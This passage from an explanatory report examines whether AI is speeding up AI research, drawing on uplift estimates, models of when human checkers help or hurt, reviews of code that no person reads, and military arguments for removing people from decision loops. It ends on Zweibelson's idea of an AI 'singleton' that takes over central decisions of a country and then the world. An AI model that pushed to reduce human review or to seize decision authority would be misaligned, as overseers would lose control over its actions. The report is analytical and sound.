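Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate uplift from behaviour instead. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and coding and other work substitute for each other moderately (σ = 1), then uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

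This estimate hardly changes with σ. If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers finish their coding quickly and spend the time they save on other things. AI must then have made them at least 23 times faster at coding for them to produce eight times the code, and uplift is 2.75. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI need only have made them about four times faster at it, and uplift is 3.07. For an eightfold rise in code output, the differences in coding speed and in time spent coding happen to nearly cancel out, so Kwa doesn't have to know σ.

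His estimate depends on whether a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function, roughly the central estimate from METR's trial, the range becomes 1.8 to 2.1. His overall guess is 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

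Anthropic's stricter test is whether AI has caused a *sustained doubling of the overall pace* of the company's progress. In April 2026, in the safety documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company put the acceleration "well short of" that, with gains mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast.

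Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions. Anthropic hasn't published its method for estimating the overall speed-up. It also reached a related conclusion, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic had to rely on the survey because its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests.

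The conclusion also depends on how much uplift it takes to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if staff were right about their fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both numbers and guesses that an uplift of about 5 would be enough. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives 3.5. The table applies each of these views to Kwa's estimate and to the staff's, assuming that overall progress rises as a fixed power of uplift.

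| Uplift needed to double overall progress | Overall speed-up if uplift is 2.5 | Overall speed-up if uplift is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (Anthropic) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 (Redwood Research) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 (Kwa) | 1.7 | 2.1 |

On the first view, Anthropic is far below its threshold. On the third, it had passed the threshold by March 2026, if its staff estimated their own gains correctly. An uplift of 2.5 is below the threshold on all three views, so Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, though its margin of safety is much less certain.

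The threshold also counts only the acceleration that AI causes. Kwa points out that Anthropic's computing power is growing as well. If it triples every year, Greenblatt's formula gives a further 1.6-fold rise in research input each year, which doesn't count towards the doubling.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubling of pace could be a one-off gain, so Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

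1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. A doubling of research effort therefore buys about one doubling of efficiency, which makes *r* equal to 1.
2. Among past models, a doubling of training compute went with a rise of about 4.5 points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
3. Acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double research effort again. This requires each point to raise effort by about 15%, which is a logarithmic rate and comes to nearly 17% when compounded.

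To estimate the actual gain per point, they took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and assumed that AI had provided no uplift in February 2025. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. Because this is below 15%, they conclude that AI progress was not in a self-sustaining acceleration over that period. They describe the calculation as very rough, and it leaves out or simplifies several things:

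- **Computing power for experiments.** Staff reported their own productivity, but research effort also includes experiments. The 9% is therefore probably too high, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is itself an overestimate. Kwa's 2.5 would give about 6%.
- **The recent trend.** The 9% is an average since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising. If half of the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, each of those would be worth about 17%, which is above the threshold.
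- **Money.** The calculation omits the economic feedback loop, partly because it is slower.
- **Scale.** The second step assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute does, even though Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains depend on scale.
- **The index itself.** A point on a general benchmark scale may add little to a model's research ability, or a lot.

The result is also very sensitive to the first step, which relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Gundlach and colleagues found growth of only 1.5-fold a year for small models. In 2026, Anson Ho estimated tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model, including training after the initial run. The table shows how the threshold changes if everything else stays the same.

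| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough, though Kwa's 6% would not. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers *r* and raises the threshold again. "Not yet" is the most reasonable reading of this evidence, but changing one disputed input to the calculation could reverse that answer.

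### Estimates of *r* for AI software

Other researchers have estimated *r* for AI software from longer historical records. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered whether software improvements alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, could cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work and a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues as finding that software progress would not accelerate by itself with a constant number of human researchers. Any acceleration would have to come from AI systems joining the research workforce.

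Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated whether AI progress would accelerate or fade after AI research was fully automated. They measured progress in three subfields of AI and compared it with the number of people publishing papers in each. Progress would accelerate if *r*, the quantity they estimated, is above 1. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals extend well below 1, so the data are consistent with either outcome.

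Chan and colleagues list reasons why these estimates could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly over the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they credit to research may be due to larger training runs. This would make *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. Counting authors is a crude measure of research labour because the count depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. The estimates also measure the efficiency of training AI systems, not of running them.

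### From *r* to five weeks

In their paper's best-known projection, Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of AI progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values in Jones's equation, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

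The λ of 1.40 is unusual because it is above the cap of 1 in Jones's model. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the projected pace still reaches tenfold, but in about 23 months instead of 17.

The projected doublings also become implausibly fast. The ninth takes about two weeks, and the equation reaches infinity roughly two months later, yet long training runs take three months or more. Developers could get around this by repeatedly improving a model after its initial training, but Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on how far this can go. They also note that economists have tested these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the projected growth.

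The projection assumes that AI systems do all of the research, that *r* stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on experimental compute mixed, and they have no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider an explosion far from certain.

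Chan and colleagues estimate the artificial workforce more simply. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day, and in one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers' worth of work a day. Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level without costing more to run, and it counts all the computing power OpenAI uses to serve its customers.

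They also mention a tentative extrapolation of METR's time horizon, in which AI systems would complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. This assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, as it has recently, for nearly two more years. Like Tadepalli's estimate, it also uses the length of a research task to measure difficulty, but length may not be what makes a task hard for AI systems.

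Several of the paper's authors work for companies that would gain if people believed AI was progressing rapidly, although Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper's recommendations would also subject those companies to more regulation, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely.

### Signs of acceleration, and the sceptics

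If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, the capabilities of new models should be rising faster than before. Mythos Preview briefly seemed to show this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the model's release, reproduces Anthropic's estimates of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed with Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends on a jump of about 8 points in the two months before April 2026, a very short period from which to infer a trend.

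The jump has other possible explanations. Mythos Preview may be a larger model, in which case it used computing power that would otherwise have produced several smaller improvements. Anthropic's internal scores may also be higher than Epoch AI's independent ones. The technology writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive rise, although the blog post suggests his conversion contained errors.

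Later results support Naam's doubts about the trend. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the earlier rate of 14 to 15. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is hard to reconcile with the rising success rates in OpenAI's post, unless Naam and OpenAI were describing different tasks.

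A steady index is good evidence against a large acceleration so far, but weaker evidence about the next few years. Companies have been adding researchers and chips quickly throughout this period. If ideas are also getting harder to find, AI assistance might be offsetting a slowdown that the index would otherwise show.

In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, disputed that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as broadly capable as a person. His objection concerns how capable AI is now, not how fast it is improving, but it bears on full automation, which the tenfold projection assumes.

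To settle how close AI is to sustaining its own improvement, researchers would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. both ask for these figures. Cunningham et al. found almost no data on spending on AI systems, the most direct measure of how much research the companies are buying from machines.

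## When people and AI systems do better together

Researchers at AI companies mostly work alongside AI systems and rarely hand whole projects over to them. J. C. R. Licklider described this kind of partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, before any machine could take part in it. He borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes relationships like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other.

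Licklider contrasted symbiosis with two existing kinds of system. In one, the machine extended a person's arm or eye, and the person supplied all the direction. The other was meant to be fully automatic but fell short, so people did what the machine could not. In a symbiosis, each side would do what the other did badly. People are flexible but slow and error-prone, while computers are fast and accurate but can do only a few elementary operations at a time. People would also handle situations that are individually very unlikely but together too common to neglect.

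Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, for example by searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, after which he needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that one person is a poor sample. If his figure were typical, a machine that did all the preparation instantly would make such work nearly seven times faster.

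Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who later invented the computer mouse, set out a related programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), which aimed to use technology to directly help individuals understand complicated situations. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes and find solutions. Engelbart planned to study how people reach their present level of effectiveness because he expected this to reveal ways to raise it.

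Both men compared the partnership with a person working alone. They had little reason to compare it with a machine working alone, because no machine could do the work. AI systems can now do many such tasks, which allows a stricter standard called complementarity, where a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. A partnership that falls short of this standard may still help the person, but giving the task to whichever of the two does it better would produce better results.

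### A simple model of a checked answer

Suppose an AI system answers questions and is right with probability *a*. A person checks every answer, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides a share *f* of the right ones. The accuracy of the team is:

team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Here a(1 − f) is the share of answers that the AI gets right and the person leaves alone, and (1 − a)c is the share that the AI gets wrong and the person corrects. The person improves on the AI only if (1 − a)c is greater than a·f, or equivalently if:

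c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. At 80% accuracy the odds are 4 to 1, so the person must correct errors at more than four times the rate at which they spoil correct answers. At 98% the odds are 49 to 1. The table shows what happens as the AI improves while a person keeps correcting half of its errors and spoiling 5% of its correct answers.

| AI alone | Team | Highest *f* at which this person would help |
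|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 95.0% | 0.05% |

This person improves the weakest AI's results but makes the strongest AI's results worse. The effect turns from helpful to harmful when the AI's odds of being right reach 10 to 1, or about 91% accuracy. The person checks equally well in each case, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake.

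The formula does not include the person's accuracy when working alone. Someone less accurate than the AI overall can still help if they know which of its answers to distrust. If the person accepts every answer, *c* and *f* are both zero and the team is as accurate as the AI, while a person who ignores the AI makes the team as accurate as they are alone. When the person is more accurate than the AI, complementarity also requires the team to beat the person's own accuracy.

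The model treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but they probably are not. The errors that remain as an AI improves may be the hardest for people to spot, which would lower *c*. People may also override a reliable system less often, which would lower *f*. The model also counts all mistakes equally. If leaving an AI error in place does at least five times as much damage as changing a correct answer to a wrong one, the person in the table is worth having even when the AI is 98% accurate.

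Chess is the usual example of a task where human partners helped computers until the programs became much stronger. The year after Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he played a match in which both players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs using several ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and programs, including grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov credited the way they worked with the programs. Chess programs are now so much stronger than any human player that a person who overrides one usually makes the move worse, and few people still expect a human partner to add much. This fits the model, although chess is unusually favourable to machines because its rules define what counts as winning.

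### Deciding and creating

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, selected from 5,126. To combine measures as different as accuracy and quality, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation.

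On average, the teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.23). If results follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better member's results. The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
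| People created open-ended content | +0.19 |
| People alone did better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content is not statistically significant, because it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creating content and making decisions is significant. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that creating something mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In the decision experiments, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say. Only three of the more than 100 experiments divided the work into separate subtasks in advance.

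The strongest influence was which member was better alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues offer an explanation that fits the accuracy model, which is that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks:

- People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone. The AI was right 73% of the time, and the team 69%.
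- People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but the team reached 90%.

These figures limit the possible values of *c* and *f* but do not determine them. On the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors and spoiled no more than 14% of its correct answers. On the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected some errors. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference in results comes from how well people could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

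Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using almost entirely different studies. As of 26 October 2026, they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result is less certain because only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and the estimate falls to −0.20 in size when outlying experiments are excluded. The loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this is not good evidence that teams are getting worse relative to their better members.

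The two analyses share several weaknesses. Published experiments may not resemble real workplaces, where people have months to learn a tool. Peer review also takes time, which means many recent results probably come from models that better ones have since replaced. The results vary so much from study to study that the average is a poor guide to any one job, such as diagnosing patients or grading essays. The experiments also leave out tasks that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone, which is the kind of work Licklider most hoped for.

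### Programmers with and without AI

Programming has the longest series of field measurements, but most compare programmers who use AI with programmers who do not, so they cannot show complementarity. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

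METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original developers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial. One participant never finished a task on which AI was forbidden.

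The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so the results probably understate how much it helped. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that an AI could finish in two. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

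METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings without a control group. A researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026 and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI tools. Estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures depend on the model's estimates and cover only tasks for which the staff had chosen to use AI.

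In its latest study design, METR gives every participant an AI system and varies how good it is. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot is evidence that a better AI makes a better team, but it used only one task, which a computer could score, and AI systems tend to do best on tasks of that kind.

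Outside programming trials, the best evidence that teams can speed up research comes from Anthropic. METR reviewed the company's internal data from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its conclusions. Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

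### When output outruns review

If an AI system produces work faster than a person can check it, the person has to check less of it or slow the system down. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

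He et al. analyzed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. After ten months, average output was 2.09 times its earlier level. They cautiously attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to AI, and the rest may reflect other changes across the company. They consider the company close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

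Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company mostly responded by moving review to AI systems:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

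Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that received written comments from people still rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

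The effect on quality is unclear. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes unusually often. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these findings cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain or faults that nobody has found yet. The lost reviews may also have been catching few problems. A silent approval may involve careful reading, but if it does not, *c* is close to zero and removing the reviewer changes almost nothing.

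Other studies of software companies also find that review offsets much of the gain. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 companies. After they introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the time from submitting a pull request to adopting it rose by 49%. Reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. The rate at which companies finished planned tasks showed no statistically significant change.

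*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that the elasticity of substitution σ between AI and human effort is 0.25, so neither can easily replace the other. In the standard formula with equal weights, unlimited AI effort would then raise output by only about 26% if human effort stayed the same. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that in the paper's data AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, a gain of the same order.

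People now disagree sharply about the human role in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human deliberation as the bottleneck and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Developers who still review AI-written code report fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, which may let problems accumulate.

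### Over-reliance, lost skill and better designs

Review overload worsens over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's suggestions without looking for further information. In the accuracy model, over-reliance drives *c* towards zero. People can also rely too little on AI because they dislike or distrust automation, which raises *f*, but over-reliance is harder to notice. If an AI is 98% accurate, a checker who approves everything is wrong only once in 50 answers, so the team looks excellent even though the checker contributes nothing. Over-reliance becomes dangerous when others believe someone is checking, for example when a manager uses a riskier system because a person signs off its work.

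People may also lose the skill that makes them useful. If the person in the model gets out of practice and corrects a quarter of the AI's errors instead of half, a team with an 80% accurate AI falls from 86% to 81%, one point better than the AI alone. Researchers have less evidence about skill loss than about performance in a single session. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their estimates do not establish how learning or skill changes over longer periods. They cite a 2025 experiment in high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, who concluded that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. Whether experienced professionals lose skill in the same way is a separate question, and it matters more as AI improves, because errors become rarer and people get less practice at finding them.

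Having the AI explain its answers has been a popular remedy, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, teams gained more over people working alone when the AI explained its answers. That does not mean they came closer to outperforming whichever member was better alone, and a fluent explanation might make a wrong answer more convincing.

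Giving a person and an AI the parts of a task that each does better looks more promising than having both make the same decision. In the 2024 analysis, the three experiments that did this showed a small gain over the better of the two working alone, but it could easily have been due to chance. In 2026, with more data, teams with some division of labour did significantly better on this measure than teams without it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because experiments with divided work may also differ from the others in other ways.

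Having people check only the doubtful cases could improve accuracy even when the AI is much better than they are. Suppose an AI gets 98 of 100 answers right and can flag ten answers that contain, on average, 1.6 of its two errors. If the person from the earlier table checks only those ten, they correct 0.8 errors and spoil 0.42 correct answers on average, so accuracy rises from 98% to about 98.4%. If the same person checks all 100, it falls to 94.1%. Selective checking also cuts the workload by 90%, but it depends on the AI flagging the answers most likely to be wrong, and nobody will catch errors in the answers it doesn't flag.

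He and colleagues make similar recommendations for software. They advise companies to set targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes don't need human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

One AI system can also check another, as in AutoAnalysis. Vaccaro and colleagues set the rules for including studies, and AI agents then applied them to 15,495 records. An agent built on a different company's model re-checked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the initial decisions about which papers to keep and 83% of the decisions made after a full reading. People also checked samples of the same size by hand. This division of labour is close to the one Licklider proposed. However, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that different models may make similar errors, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that both are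 right.

### A passing stage or a lasting arrangement

Licklider thought the partnership might be temporary. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. A group advising the US Air Force had estimated that machines could not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. The interim has already lasted much longer than 15 years.

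Based on OpenAI's latest figures, the advantage of pairing a person with an AI system could end soon for some kinds of work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. At a 46% success rate, the odds are below 1 to 1, so almost anyone who can tell good work from bad improves the result. If the odds kept growing at the same pace, they would pass 10 to 1 in about 16 months, early in 2028, and the person in the model would then do more harm than good on these tasks. Two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast, and there is no reason to expect the person's checking to stay the same.

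Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's agents succeed alone on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for running models. People might therefore stop being useful as checkers at different times in different jobs, even within one laboratory. According to Eastwood, Demirer and his colleagues also expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks. If they are right, the current limits on review come more from today's tools than from permanent human limitations.

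The case for a lasting partnership depends on the kind of judgement involved. The accuracy model assumes that every question has a right answer that does not depend on the person. This is true of whether a program runs or a bird is a warbler, and people may have no role in answering such questions once machines are accurate enough. It is not true of what a company should build, or of whether a patient should accept a risky operation for a chance of a longer life. An AI might predict the patient's choice better than a doctor could, but the patient would still have to make it. Human judgement could therefore remain valuable for setting goals even if it is no longer useful for checking facts.

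This argument seems right, but it leaves people a smaller role than its supporters often suggest. Setting goals takes far less time than the work it directs, so a few people could direct a great deal of machine work. Those people might earn high returns, for the same reason that other tasks machines cannot do keep their value. Licklider wrote only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". Authority over goals can also weaken, as code review did at He's company, where people kept the right to object but used it on a shrinking share of the changes.

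How long people can meaningfully set goals depends on how fast AI improves. If progress stays near its present pace, they have years between major changes to notice a badly chosen goal. At the pace Chan and colleagues project, a company whose directors reviewed its goals every three months would see about two and a half years' worth of progress, at today's rate, between reviews. Military commanders already face a more extreme version of this problem, because they may have only seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation.

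## Military human-machine teaming and the speed of machine decisions

Military theorists often treat a fight as a contest between two decision cycles. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described the cycle as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation before the other can respond. If machines can complete all four steps in less time than a person needs for one, waiting for a person's approval slows a side down. Some military writers have therefore borrowed the word "singularity" for the point at which people can no longer keep up with combat.

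This argument assumes only that machines are quick and reasonably accurate, not that they can outthink a general or set off an intelligence explosion by designing their successors. It also adds a deadline to the model of accuracy when a person checks an AI's answers, because a correction is useless after the missile has landed.

### One engagement, three loops

Suppose a radar guarding a base detects a rocket 6 kilometres away, flying at 500 metres a second. The rocket will land in 12 seconds. The defence system needs 2 seconds to track and identify it, and an interceptor has to leave at least 5 seconds before impact, so 5 seconds remain for a decision.

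- With a human **in the loop**, the system recommends a launch and waits. An operator who needs 4 seconds to read the display and approve will stop the rocket. If ten rockets arrive together, the same operator can approve only one launch in time.
- With a human **on the loop**, the system launches by itself while the operator watches and can cancel. It can engage all ten rockets, but the operator has time to think about cancelling only one of the launches.
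- With the human **out of the loop**, the system picks its targets and fires, and nobody can intervene during the engagement. Against these ten rockets, the result is almost the same as with a human on the loop.

On-the-loop and out-of-the-loop defences differ more when the radar detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second, because it will take four minutes to arrive. The American military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes on-the-loop defences that attack rockets at once but may need a person's decision when they detect something as large as an aircraft. The operator then has time to try the radio or call air traffic control. An out-of-the-loop system that mistook an airliner for a bomber would fire without a person's decision.

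Armies already use the first two arrangements. *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023), a study by students at the US Army War College, places the US Army's artillery fire-control software in the first group. It places the Patriot air-defence system and the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles in the second.

Decisions can be "too fast for people" because there are too many of them or because there is too little time for each one. The single operator facing ten rockets has the first problem, since ten operators with one rocket each could approve every launch. If the radar had detected a rocket only 4 kilometres away, there would be one second to decide, and adding operators would not help because each needs four seconds.

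### The Chinese battlefield singularity

Elsa Kania studied Chinese-language sources on military AI for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She found that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a battlefield "singularity", when the human mind could no longer keep up with the pace of AI-driven combat. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Intelligent machines would do most of the fighting, while people remained planners, administrators and commanders with ultimate authority. Some PLA writers also accepted that future warfare might require taking people out of the loop, a position that went beyond the US military's official one.

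Kania uses "AI" to mean narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks. The battlefield singularity therefore resembles what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a gain in speed without a better kind of mind, though here the gain applies to only some of what minds do.

Much of the Chinese interest came from a 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and one Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is weak in the most important respects, because both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change and everyone agrees who has won, whereas commanders work with missing and deliberately false information.

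Kania didn't expect the PLA to adopt full autonomy soon. It had no formal AI strategy at the time, and its officers probably disagreed with one another. PLA commanders tend to keep decisions at high levels, and some use modern communications to bypass subordinates and direct individual units. Commanders who hesitate to trust their subordinates may also hesitate to trust machines. The Chinese Communist Party controls the army and would be wary of any system that might threaten its authority. In 2017 the technology company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they produced comments calling the Party corrupt and incompetent.

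The same distrust could also encourage the use of AI. Kania points out that AI might appeal to leaders who want to work around poorly trained subordinates, although automated systems often need more skilled people to run them. Her evidence shows what Chinese officers were writing in 2017, but it is weaker evidence of what the PLA would build or how it would fight.

### From narrow AI to a singleton

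Zweibelson extends the argument about speed much further. In an article published alongside *Whale Songs*, Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, borrows Bostrom's term "singleton" for a single decision-making authority at the highest level of human organisation. Bostrom's singleton could be a world government, but Zweibelson concentrates on an AI that takes over the central decisions of a country and then of the whole world. Across the two articles, he gets there in five steps:

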